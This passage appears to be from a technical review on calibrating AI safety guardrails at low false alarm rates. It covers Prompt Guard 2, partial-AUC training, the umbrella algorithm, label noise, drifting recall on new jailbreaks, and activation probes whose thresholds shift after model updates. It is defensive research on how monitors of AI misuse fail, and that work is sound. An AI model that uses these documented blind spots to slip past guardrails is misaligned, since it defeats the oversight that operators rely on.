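$$(1-\bar{s}_1+\bar{s}_0)^2+\text{Var}(s_1)+\text{Var}(s_0)$$

which requires only the mean and variance of each group's scores. The harmless group contains only the items above a threshold that the method learns during training. The computing time per step then grows with the number of items instead of the number of pairs.

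### How much the special training gains

The next table gives one result for each method. On every scale in it, a perfect classifier scores 1 or 100%.

| Method | Task | Measure | Log loss | Full-AUROC training | Low-range training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narasimhan and Agarwal | Blood clots in lung scans | Recall at 10% | – | 58.4% | 61.3% |
| Gerke and colleagues | Simulated disease markers | Average recall, 0 to 20% | 59% | – | 62% |
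| Zhu and colleagues | Melanoma images | Partial AUC, 0 to 30% | 0.765 | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Yao and colleagues | Enlarged hearts on X-rays | Partial AUC, 5% to 50% | 0.699 | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Vehicles among other images | Partial AUC, 0 to 30% | 0.888 | 0.904 | 0.956 |

Low-range training gives the better result in every row, but some of the gains are weakly supported. The recall figures for lung scans correspond to 84 of 137 clots for the structural SVM and 80 for the method it was compared with, a difference of four clots. Yao and colleagues tested on only 234 X-rays, and training on full AUROC gives most of the same gain over log loss. In the simulation by Gerke and colleagues, the median result was the same for both methods. They also used partial AUC to choose how strongly their method penalised complex models, but log loss to choose this for ordinary regression,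 so the weight may not explain all of the difference in the averages.

Low-range training can also do worse than full-AUROC training. Narasimhan and Agarwal tested five standard datasets over false alarm rates from 2% to 5%, and their structural SVM beat full-AUROC training on only two. On a9a, one of the other three, average recall was 27% with the structural SVM and 43% with full-AUROC training. A version that optimised a closer but non-convex approximation reached 37%, so the choice of approximation explains part of the gap.

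Training for exactly the operator's false alarm rate may also be a mistake. When the target for the lung scans was recall at a 10% false alarm rate, training on the range from 0 to 10% worked best, and training on 5% to 10% with the same method did no better than full-AUROC training. Narasimhan and Agarwal recommend training on a wider range than the target because models trained on a very narrow range do poorly on new data, especially when the training set is small.

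The evidence from neural networks is weakest at the low false alarm rates that guardrails need. These tests used upper limits of 30% or 50%, so false alarm rates below 1% made up at most a thirtieth of the range, and the range for the X-rays excluded them entirely. A method could raise partial AUC over the range up to 30% while lowering recall at a 1% false alarm rate. The tests also used images and molecules instead of prompts. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) addresses data in which only some positive items have labels, such as an operator's few confirmed attacks and large amount of unlabelled traffic.

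### Prompt Guard 2

Meta's Prompt Guard is a small open model that screens text for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Meta released a second version in 2025 as part of LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails for AI agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta uses the set in production. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* compares the versions on English jailbreaks.

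| Model | Parameters | AUROC | Recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 86 million | 0.987 | 21.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 22 million | 0.995 | 88.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 86 million | 0.998 | 97.5% |

AUROC ranks the three models correctly but makes them look almost equally good. The first version had an AUROC of 0.987 even though it missed nearly four-fifths of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate.

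The two figures for Prompt Guard 1 also show where its errors were. Its area under the curve was 0.013 short of perfect. Recall was at most 21.2% at every false alarm rate up to 1%, so at least 0.0079 of the missing area lies in that range. So little is left for the rest of the curve that recall must reach at least 85% at a false alarm rate of 5%. A few per cent of harmless prompts scored higher than most attacks, but the model separated the rest very well. An operator who could tolerate 5% false alarms could have fixed most of the problem by moving the threshold, but one with a 1% budget needed a better model.

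Meta credits a new loss function for the improvement. Prompt Guard 2 still trains on log loss but adds a penalty based on energy, an idea from earlier research on recognising inputs unlike the training data. The model computes one number for "benign" and another for "malicious", called logits, and converts them to probabilities. In the usual definition, the energy of an input is

$$E(x) = -\log\!\left(e^{f_{\text{benign}}(x)}+e^{f_{\text{malicious}}(x)}\right)$$

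so a very large logit gives a very negative energy. Meta penalises large negative energies on benign prompts.

If a model gives a benign training prompt logits of 3 for benign and −3 for malicious, it estimates a 0.25% chance that the prompt is malicious, which is already a good answer. Changing the logits to 10 and 0 would still reduce the log loss, because the estimated chance would fall to 0.005%. But it would also move the energy from about −3 to −10, so the penalty discourages this change. According to Meta, the penalty keeps the model from overfitting to the benign prompts in its training data, so text resembling known attacks reliably gets the highest scores even when the prompts are of an unfamiliar kind.

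Unlike partial AUC training, the penalty applies to benign prompts in general rather than only the highest-scoring ones, and it involves no false alarm budget. Prompt Guard 2 is therefore good evidence that changes in training can greatly improve recall at a strict threshold, but it does not show whether maximising partial AUC would do the same.

Meta changed more than the loss between versions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the first Prompt Guard as a classifier with separate labels for jailbreaks and injections. Meta dropped the injection label because it was too broad to be useful, and the new version flags only explicit attempts to override instructions. Meta also added synthetic injections to the training data, along with attacks that testers had found against earlier versions, and changed how the model splits text into tokens so that extra spaces can't disguise an attack.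 The large model kept the same size and base model, which rules out scale as the cause. But Meta reports no version trained on the new data with the old loss, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

The benchmark is also private, and the improvement is smaller elsewhere. Meta ran both versions in the AgentDojo test environment, with thresholds that reduced the agents' useful work by 3%. The share of attacks prevented rose from 67.6% to 81.2%. This comparison also fixes how much the classifier may disrupt useful work, and Prompt Guard 2 is still clearly better, but by 14 percentage points instead of 76.

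Mozilla.ai's documentation page *prompt guard* reports that Prompt Guard 2, at its shipped threshold, caught 97.3% of attacks in the Gandalf dataset and flagged 3.2% of the harmless prompts in NotInject. At the same threshold, its F1 on Deepset's prompt injections was only 0.24. Prompt Guard 2's narrower definition of an attack may explain part of this, since a prompt can be labeled an injection in Deepset without openly trying to override anything. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page recommends fine-tuning the model on data from the application it will protect.

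### Cheaper ways to train for few false alarms

Training safety classifiers directly for low false alarm rates still seems to be rare. In a small test of partial AUC training on activations, Gao's refusal probe improved at a 10% false alarm budget and got worse at 5%. More typically, Kezins and colleagues gave their guardrail classifiers a standard output layer and chose the threshold with the Youden index, which maximises recall minus the false alarm rate. With this rule, classifier A would flag 16% of harmless items.

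Developers can also keep the standard loss and change the training data. *TWGuard* compared training sets with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts to one that better matched real traffic. Training on the realistic mix produced about a fifth as many false positives as training on a balanced set with extra generated examples, and about a ninth as many as training on a balanced set without them. Precision, recall and F1 stayed high in all versions.

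Part of that reduction may only reflect a change in the effective threshold. Adding harmless examples lowers the probability of harm that a model assigns to every prompt, so it flags fewer prompts at the same threshold even if it ranks them no better. *TWGuard* reports that the mix mainly affects the trade-off between precision and recall. To find out whether the ranking improved, a developer would have to reset each version's threshold to the same false alarm rate and compare recall. The same check works for an energy penalty, a weight on harmless items or a partial AUC loss, and a developer who already has a model trained on log loss can use that model as the baseline.

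## Whether so low a rate can be measured and guaranteed

Comparing classifiers at the same false alarm rate requires knowing each one's rate, which a tester can only estimate from a limited number of harmless items.

### Why the obvious threshold fails half the time

The obvious method is to set the threshold so that a share α of the calibration items score above it. Tong and colleagues tested this in a simulation that drew scores from the same distributions as those of the invented classifier A. They generated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 harmless and 500 harmful items, and set a threshold for each so that at most 5% of its harmless items scored higher. Only about half of these thresholds kept the actual false alarm rate within 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

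The method fails so often because it has no safety margin. If a calibration set happens to contain fewer high-scoring harmless items than usual, the threshold ends up too low, and it is too low about as often as it is too high. With 1,000 harmless items and a 1% budget, the true rate would be between about 0.55% and 1.8% in 95 of 100 calibrations. In the service with a million requests a day, that means 5,500 to 18,000 false alarms a day against a budget of 10,000.

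### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues' remedy, the umbrella algorithm, calculates how much margin is needed. The user chooses α and a second number, δ, which is the acceptable chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds α. A δ of 5% gives 95% confidence. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Split the harmless examples at random into two halves, and train the classifier on one half together with the harmful examples.
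2. Score the $n$ harmless items in the other half and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank $k$, calculate the chance $v(k)$ that a threshold at the $k$-th lowest score breaks the budget.
4. Take the lowest rank for which $v(k)$ is at most δ, and flag new items that score strictly higher than the score at that rank.

To find $v(k)$, let $c$ be the ideal cut-off, which exactly a share α of all harmless items would exceed. A threshold at rank $k$ breaks the budget only if it is below $c$, and then at most $n-k$ of the $n$ calibration scores can be above $c$. Each score has a chance α of being above $c$, so the number above it follows a binomial distribution:

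$$v(k)=\sum_{i=0}^{n-k}\binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^{i}(1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

With 1,000 calibration items, a 1% budget and 95% confidence, the algorithm sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score. Four calibration items then score above it instead of ten, and the chance of exceeding the budget is 2.9%. Allowing a fifth item above the threshold would raise that chance to 6.6%.

The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the score distribution and however bad the classifier. But it assumes that the calibration items and future harmless items are drawn independently from the same population, which may no longer be true when products or users change.

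### How many harmless items it takes

The strictest threshold the algorithm can choose is the highest calibration score. Even that fails if all $n$ scores happen to be below the ideal cut-off, which has a probability of $(1-\alpha)^n$. This probability must be at most δ, so

$$n \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

For 95% confidence, this is roughly three divided by the budget.

| False alarm budget | Minimum number of held-out harmless items |
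|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

A calibration set of the minimum size can certify only a threshold that none of its own items exceed. Such a threshold is usually much stricter than necessary, which lowers recall. The next table shows average results for classifier A with a 1% budget and 95% confidence.

| Calibration items | Items allowed above the threshold | Average true false alarm rate | Average recall |
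|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 35% |
| Distribution known exactly | – | 1.00% | 37% |

Common guardrail test sets are near the low end of this range. The table below compares how many false alarms simple counting and the umbrella algorithm would each allow at 1%. For BIPIA and Deepset, it uses the harmless inputs that Jawad and colleagues set aside for checking their guardrails.

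| Test set | Harmless items | Allowed by counting | Allowed with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AegisSafetyTest | 127 | 1 | No valid threshold |
| Deepset | 248 | 2 | No valid threshold |
| XSTest | 368 | 3 | 0 |
| BIPIA | 897 | 8 | 3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,158 | 11 | 5 |
| ToxicChat | 2,491 | 24 | 16 |

None of these sets could certify a 0.1% budget. An operator can collect requests more easily than a benchmark publisher, because a service with a million requests a day receives 5,990 in about nine minutes. But that traffic may come from one time zone or include many near-identical requests from a single program, so the operator should sample over a longer period.

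If harmless examples are scarce, the developer can assume a shape for the score distribution instead. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a lung cancer dataset with only 31 patients in the class whose error rate they want to limit. The umbrella algorithm would need 59 held-out patients for a 5% limit. Their alternative assumes that the features in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, and calculates the threshold from the fitted curves, so it has no minimum sample size. This is risky for a guardrail with a very small false alarm budget, because the threshold depends on the extreme end of the curve, where there are few or no data to check the assumption.

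Sampling error also affects comparisons between classifiers. Tong and colleagues plot a range of plausible recalls for each guaranteed false alarm limit, and these ranges together form an NP-ROC band. One classifier is clearly better at a given budget only if its whole range lies above the other's. In a simulation with 1,000 items, the bands were far enough apart to show which classifier was better for budgets below 5%. With gene data from 498 neuroblastoma samples, the bands for two common methods overlapped at every budget, though a leaderboard without such ranges would still have ranked one above the other.

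### Steps, tasks and sessions

All these calculations depend on what counts as one item. An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a false alarm at any step interrupts the user. If the steps are independent and each has a false alarm rate of $p$, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is $1-(1-p)^n$, the same formula as for an agent's repeated attempts.

| Steps in a task | False alarms per task at 5% per step | False alarms per task at 1% per step | Rate per step needed for 1% per task |
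|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.9% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 40% | 9.6% | 0.10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 0.05% |

Anthropic's agent classifier flagged 0.4% of harmless actions after its second stage. At that rate, a session of 100 harmless actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if the actions were independent.

The steps in a real task are rarely independent. If the same odd file name sets off the alarm at every step, the false alarm rate per task may be no higher than the rate per step. At the other extreme, no task has more than one false alarm and the rates add up, so 5% per step becomes 50% over ten steps. Collecting more steps doesn't show which case applies.

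The operator can avoid the problem by calibrating on whole tasks, as Gao did in the audit of agent monitors. Each harmless task gets the highest score of any of its steps, and the umbrella algorithm uses these task scores. The guarantee then holds no matter how the steps within a task depend on each other, provided that future tasks are like those in the calibration set, including in length. A 1% budget per task requires at least 299 harmless tasks, not 299 steps. Calibrating on single steps would not save data, because holding a ten-step task to 1% would take 2,981 independent steps, about as many as 299 such tasks contain.

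### Harmful items labelled as harmless

A calibration set may also contain harmful items mislabelled as harmless. A good classifier gives these items high scores, which raises the threshold. The operator then stays well within the false alarm budget but catches fewer harmful items.

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with scores distributed like A's. Its example is equivalent to one in which 15% of the items labelled harmless are actually harmful. The threshold that flags 5% of the items labelled harmless is 2.52. Only 0.6% of truly harmless items score above it, and recall is 30%, compared with 64% if the labels were correct.

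Much smaller errors matter when the budget is strict. Suppose that a share ε of the items labelled harmless are really harmful, and that they are typical of harmful items. With false alarm rate $f$ and recall $r$, the classifier flags a share $(1-\varepsilon)f+\varepsilon r$ of the calibration set. Keeping this share within α means that

$$r \le \frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}$$

However good the classifier is, its recall therefore can't exceed 10% if the budget is 0.1% and 1% of the calibration items are mislabelled. Classifier A does slightly worse than this limit:

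| False alarm budget | A's recall, correct labels | A's recall, 1% mislabelled | True false alarm rate, 1% mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 62% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 37% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 7% | 0.03% |

*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly 5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. If 5% of a guardrail's supposedly harmless items were actually harmful, recall at a 1% budget could be at most 20%. The actual loss of recall is probably smaller, because people are more likely to mislabel borderline items than blatant ones, and borderline items tend to get lower scores.

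Guardrail tests give mixed evidence on whether apparent false alarms are really labelling errors. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a sample of eight records labelled benign. The detector had correctly flagged one of them, a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a notable portion of its guardrail's apparent false alarms had debatable labels. But *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) found that another guardrail's false alarms were overwhelmingly real errors, while 77% of the harmful-labelled items it missed were mislabelled. Those wrong labels make measured recall too low but don't move the threshold. Both guardrails' developers were judging disagreements with their own models, so neither result is neutral.

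Yao and colleagues offer a correction that lowers the threshold to allow for mislabelled items. Someone must supply a figure for the amount of mislabelling, and that figure must be certain not to be higher than the true amount. An unbiased estimate isn't enough, because it will sometimes be too high, and the corrected threshold will then break the budget. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the amount from the data, but they have to assume a particular mathematical relationship between the two classes. Without such an assumption, different combinations of error rates and class distributions can produce the same data.

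For a guardrail, it may be simpler to have people check the labels of the highest-scoring calibration items, since the threshold depends only on these. A reviewer could re-read the top 50 of 1,000 and remove any that are really harmful. The reviewer should apply the original definition of harm and not see the scores, because otherwise it becomes too easy to label real false alarms as harmful.

### Ties and interpolated rates

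Many guardrails give the same score to a large number of items. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 harmless items share the highest score, 100. The umbrella algorithm will choose 100 as the threshold for a 1% budget. If the software flags only items that score above 100, it flags nothing, so it stays within the budget but has no recall. If it flags items that score 100 or more, its false alarm rate is about 3%. The guarantee therefore holds despite ties as long as the software flags only scores strictly above the threshold.

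Coarse scores also caused an interpolation error that *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* exposed in November 2026. The reported false alarm rate was 50%, but counting the flagged harmless texts gives 1.5%. The classifier gives only two different scores, so it can flag either 1.5% of harmless texts or all of them. The threshold of 0.5 is about halfway between the two scores, so interpolating in a straight line between those two rates gave 50%.

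The error was much smaller for a classifier with finer scores, at 2.16% reported against 1.93% counted. But either the false alarm rate or recall changed for each of the 21 classifiers in the re-analysis. The mistake is easy to miss because it doesn't affect AUROC. Applying the threshold to each item and counting the alarms is an easy way to avoid it.

### Guardrails that give no score

Some guardrails have no threshold to adjust because they run on models that don't return token probabilities. Anthropic's interface for Claude has no option to return them, and OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. For such models, Jawad and colleagues choose among differently worded instructions to guarantee a cap on missed attacks, but their guarantee does not cover false alarms.

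The simpler of their two methods uses training data to write 20 candidate sets of instructions, then tests each on held-out attacks. It calculates an upper limit on each candidate's true miss rate from the number of attacks the candidate missed, using the binomial distribution as the umbrella algorithm does. Because any of the 20 candidates could pass by luck, the method divides its permitted 10% chance of failure among them, leaving 0.5% each. For the method to certify a true miss rate of at most 10%, a candidate can miss at most five of Deepset's 149 held-out attacks (3.4%) or about 67 of BIPIA's 903 (7.4%).

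This method found nothing it could certify in four of the 12 combinations of two judge models, two datasets and three caps. The more successful method produced certified instructions in all 12. It rewrites the instructions in response to test results, so full access to those results could let it gradually fit the instructions to the held-out attacks, which would make the guarantee worthless. To prevent this, the test returns very little information. Usually it confirms only that the method's estimate from the training data was cautious enough. When the estimate was not, the test returns a rounded figure, and after too many such failures the search has to stop.

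Jawad and colleagues checked the guarantee by randomly splitting the BIPIA data 50 times and repeating the search for each split, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Cap on missed attacks | Searches that certified instructions | Of these, within the cap on new attacks | Average share of attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49 of 50 | 49 | 9% |
| 30% | 50 of 50 | 50 | 15% |

The method guaranteed a miss rate within the cap at least 90% of the time, and the rate stayed within it every time. The average miss rate was about half the cap, so the guarantee was conservative, and part of that margin probably led to extra false alarms.

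The same statistics would work for a cap on false alarms, with harmless items in place of attacks. Certifying one of 20 candidates would take at least 528 harmless items for a 1% budget and at least 5,296 for a 0.1% budget. BIPIA's 897 harmless items would be enough for the 1% budget only if the candidate blocked almost none of them. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the certified instructions blocked at least 11% of BIPIA's harmless inputs, so finding instructions good enough to certify would be harder than collecting enough harmless items.

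### What a guarantee costs in recall

A study of surgical video separates the recall lost by guaranteeing a low false alarm rate from the recall lost by extending that guarantee to difficult cases. Before surgeons remove a gallbladder, they should expose the anatomy clearly enough to identify the structures they will clip and cut. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) tests software that watches the operation and either confirms that the view is adequate or asks the surgeon to keep checking. A wrong confirmation corresponds to a false alarm, and the share of adequate views confirmed in time corresponds to recall.

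Three experts rated each video, and the majority decided whether the view was adequate. One expert disagreed in 27% of the inadequate training videos, which Xiang and colleagues call disputed. They set a limit of 10% on false confirmations and compared several ways of enforcing it on the 700 training videos, always testing on videos left out of calibration.

| What the threshold controls | False confirmations, disputed videos | Adequate views confirmed in time |
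|---|---|---|
| Overall rate, on average | 20.7% | 33.2% |
| Overall rate, with 90% confidence | 17.8% | 33.2% |
| Overall rate and rate for disputed videos, each with 90% confidence | 5.2% | 10.7% |

Guaranteeing the overall rate did not measurably reduce recall. Guaranteeing the rate for disputed videos as well reduced recall by two-thirds, because the software had difficulty distinguishing these videos from adequate ones. Recall fell less with a second version of the software, from 31% to 20%.

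The full method also set limits for particular countries and equipment makers, and for confirmations that came too early. On 300 new videos, it wrongly confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed ones, while the standard threshold wrongly confirmed 8. But it confirmed only 10% of adequate views in time, compared with 35% for the standard threshold. The difference on disputed videos is based on very few cases, though it is consistent with the larger training set.

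The first part of this result may not apply to guardrails, because a 10% limit is easy to certify. With the study's 495 inadequate training videos, a 1% limit would allow four false confirmations by simple counting, but only one if the limit had to be certified with 90% confidence. Certifying the limit would then reduce recall much more, as it does for classifier A with a small calibration set.

A guardrail's errors are probably concentrated on disputed items too. Xiang and colleagues prove that, under a simple model of how experts vote, the rule with the highest recall for a given overall false alarm rate also has the highest false alarm rate on disputed items. These items most closely resemble real positives, so most of the false alarms the budget allows fall on them. For a guardrail, the disputed items would be requests that some reviewers would call harmful, such as a virologist's question.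 If such requests made up 2% of harmless traffic and accounted for all the false alarms, a guardrail with an overall false alarm rate of 1% would flag half of them.

An operator can set a separate limit for such a group, but the minimum sample must then come from that group alone. Xiang and colleagues had 135 disputed training videos and would have needed 230 to certify a 1% limit at 90% confidence. An operator who wanted to promise biologists a false alarm rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence, would need at least 299 harmless requests from biologists.

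## Whether a threshold set in testing holds in use

Calibration can guarantee a false alarm rate only for harmless items like those in the calibration set. After launch, users may start sending other kinds of harmless requests, or the operator may replace the language model whose activations a probe reads. Attackers also invent new kinds of harmful requests. If the threshold stays the same, these changes affect the false alarm rate and the miss rate differently.

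| What changes | False alarm rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless traffic | Changes | Stays the same | Changes |
| Harmful items | Stays the same | Changes | Changes |
| The model that a probe reads | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Only the share of harmful items | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |

If only the share of harmful items changes, the false alarm rate and the miss rate stay the same, because each is measured on only one class, but precision changes.

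### New harmless traffic

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a chat model's internal signals. They set thresholds using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. With a 5% false alarm budget, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, depending on which of four chat models it read. Sampling error from using only 200 calibration prompts can't explain this, because it would rarely push the true rate above 9%.

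The misplaced threshold also made the detector look better than it was. On one chat model, it caught 96.5% of attacks, averaged over 12 types, but flagged 24% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated on real users' prompts instead, they controlled false alarms better, but detectors missed a large share of some types of attack.

Gao distinguishes having enough calibration items from having items that match the deployment. A mismatch probably explains why monitors in that audit flagged nearly 20% of harmless cases with a false alarm budget of 10%, and calibrating on more Dolly prompts would not have helped. An operator can avoid this mismatch by calibrating on its own traffic, but that traffic may still change later.

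### New kinds of harm

Recall can fall while the false alarm rate stays the same. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and harmless requests from 2023, then left it unchanged for nine months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, average recall was 99.7% with weekly retraining and 95.8% without it. The detector was retrained on its own verdicts, so people had to label only the first month of data. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. Piet and colleagues expect this method to fail against an entirely new technique, and they assumed that attackers were not trying to evade this particular detector.

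*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a much larger fall in a test of ten open guardrails on unfamiliar prompts. The test used 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 written for the study. The table shows five of the guardrails.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, published prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmless prompts misjudged |
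|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 12% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 34% |

Accuracy on the new prompts mostly reflects recall, because 135 of the 145 were harmful. Judging from the totals, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful prompts from published datasets and between 29% and 36% of the new ones. With so few new prompts, each accuracy figure could be off by about eight percentage points, but that is much smaller than Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop.

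The cause is less clear. Qwen3Guard may have seen the published prompts in training, or the new ones may just be harder. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise to new prompts. By that standard the best was Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, whose accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, followed by LlamaGuard-3-1B. But both misjudged about a third of the harmless prompts. A guardrail can keep its recall on new prompts without recognising harm, as a rule that flagged prompts at random would. To find out which guardrail copes best with new prompts, a tester would have to set them all to the same false alarm rate and then compare their recall.

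### A new model under the same probe

A guardrail that reads only users' requests can stay in place when the operator upgrades the model it protects, whereas a probe reads that model's activations, which the upgrade changes.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and tested them unchanged after 12 kinds of model update. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of tests after quantisation (storing the model's weights at lower precision), but in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning.

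AUROC doesn't reflect some of the damage, because an update can move every score without changing their order. Suppose ten harmless requests score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, four harmful ones score 8.5, 10.5, 12 and 13, and the threshold is 9.5. There are 40 ways to pair a harmful request with a harmless one, and the harmful request scores higher in 38 of them, so AUROC is 0.95. The next table shows the effect of an update that adds 3 to every score or subtracts 3.

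| | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 of 10 | 3 of 4 | 0.95 |
| Every score rises by 3 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 0.95 |
| Every score falls by 3 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 4 | 0.95 |

Moving the threshold by the same 3 points would restore the original results.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this effect in real models. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with an updated version and kept the same probe and threshold. They tested 16 updates between publicly released models of up to 9 billion parameters and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 results. Each result is an average over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts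 into calibration and test sets.

The first phase had seven updates. Six of them replaced a base model, trained only to continue text, with its chat version. The second phase had nine updates, which the researchers chose using a rule they fixed before they had any test scores. Eight of these started from a model that already followed instructions.

| False alarm rate after the update | First phase | Second phase |
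|---|---|---|
| At least doubled | 8 | 2 |
| Fell by at least half | 0 | 1 |
| Changed less than that | 1 | 6 |

The false alarm rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. In the service with a million requests a day, that would mean about 151,000 daily false alarms instead of 10,000. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, and changed by no more than that in any of the 18 results. None of them met Duan's criteria for a stale probe, which use AUROC.

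Recall rose in all ten results where the false alarm rate at least doubled, for example from 40% to 79% in the Mistral case. The false alarm rate fell sharply in only one result, when version 0.2 of Mistral's chat model replaced version 0.1. It dropped by about 95%, and recall dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. This is more worrying, because an operator would have had fewer complaints from users while the probe caught about half as much harm. AUROC barely changed here either, from 0.978 to 0.973.

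The first phase probably overstates how often an ordinary upgrade breaks a threshold, because a chatbot's operator is more likely to move from one chat model to the next than from a base model to a chat model. The second phase is the better guide. The phases also used different input formats, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference in results to the kind of update.

Even the second phase's counts depend on the set-up. In both cases where the false alarm rate at least doubled, the prompt format had changed along with the model. When the researchers read activations at one position instead of averaging them over the user's message, no rate in the second phase doubled. One rate that had more than doubled with averaging fell by at least half, and so did one that had been stable. Four later steps in the training of two chat models changed false alarm rates only slightly, to between 0.78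 and 1.06 times their old values.

Even a small update can push the false alarm rate far above its target. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned the base Mistral model themselves. After 25 training steps on safety data, the false alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The false alarm rate can also change for some users even when the overall rate is stable. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the overall rate rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged the safe prompts in XSTest, which only sound harmful, about 2.2 times as often.

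### Finding and repairing a moved threshold

An operator can detect these changes without new labels by keeping the harmless prompts that set the threshold and scoring them again with the updated model. The estimated-rate check in Shire and Kim's study uses only the mean and standard deviation of these scores, which are $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ before the update and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it. If the scores follow normal distributions, the update multiplies the false alarm rate at threshold $T$ by

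$$G=\frac{1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right)}{1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}\right)}$$

The check warns the operator if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For example, if the old scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the threshold for a 1% budget is 2.326. If the update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the estimated false alarm rate is 6.4%. The higher mean alone would have given 3.4%, so the check needs both the mean and the standard deviation.

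The next table compares four checks on the first phase's updates across 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer. A combination counts as damaged if the false alarm rate on separate test prompts at least doubled or fell by at least half.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Large fall in AUROC, or a low AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
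| Count of stored prompts at or above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting works about as well as the formula and doesn't assume normal scores, so an operator with enough stored prompts can just count.

If the rate has moved, the operator can set a new threshold using the new scores for the same prompts. In the nine first-phase results, this brought the false alarm rate, averaged over many splits of the data, to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A single new threshold still needs the same safety margin as the original one.

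Resetting the threshold after an update doesn't necessarily restore recall. In the worst Mistral case, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the threshold was reset. Duan's results also suggest this. For probes that detect harmful prompts, median recall at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 10 points after updates, even with a separate threshold for each updated model.

Duan repaired AUROC by mapping the new activations back onto the old ones, which worked in all 111 cases that needed it. But when Shire and Kim tried two such mappings with the old threshold, the false alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one mapping and in 13 of the 27 with the other. An operator who uses this repair still has to remeasure the false alarm rate.

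Retraining a text classifier can also change what its scores mean. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a way to keep thresholds consistent across versions by converting each version's scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 stands for a false alarm rate of 1% and 0.5 for a rate of 0.1%. The conversion needs only harmless items. In a test on credit card fraud, the threshold for a 0.1% false alarm rate flagged 0.1005% of new legitimate transactions.

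### Whether a drifting budget is a false promise

Critics of fixed budgets can fairly object that a company that promises a false alarm rate of 1% and delivers 15% has misled its users. Other measures would not have prevented this, because a guardrail that blocks requests needs a threshold whichever measure its developer used, and accuracy or F1 at that threshold can drift too. AUROC stayed steady in Shire and Kim's tests only because it does not depend on the threshold.

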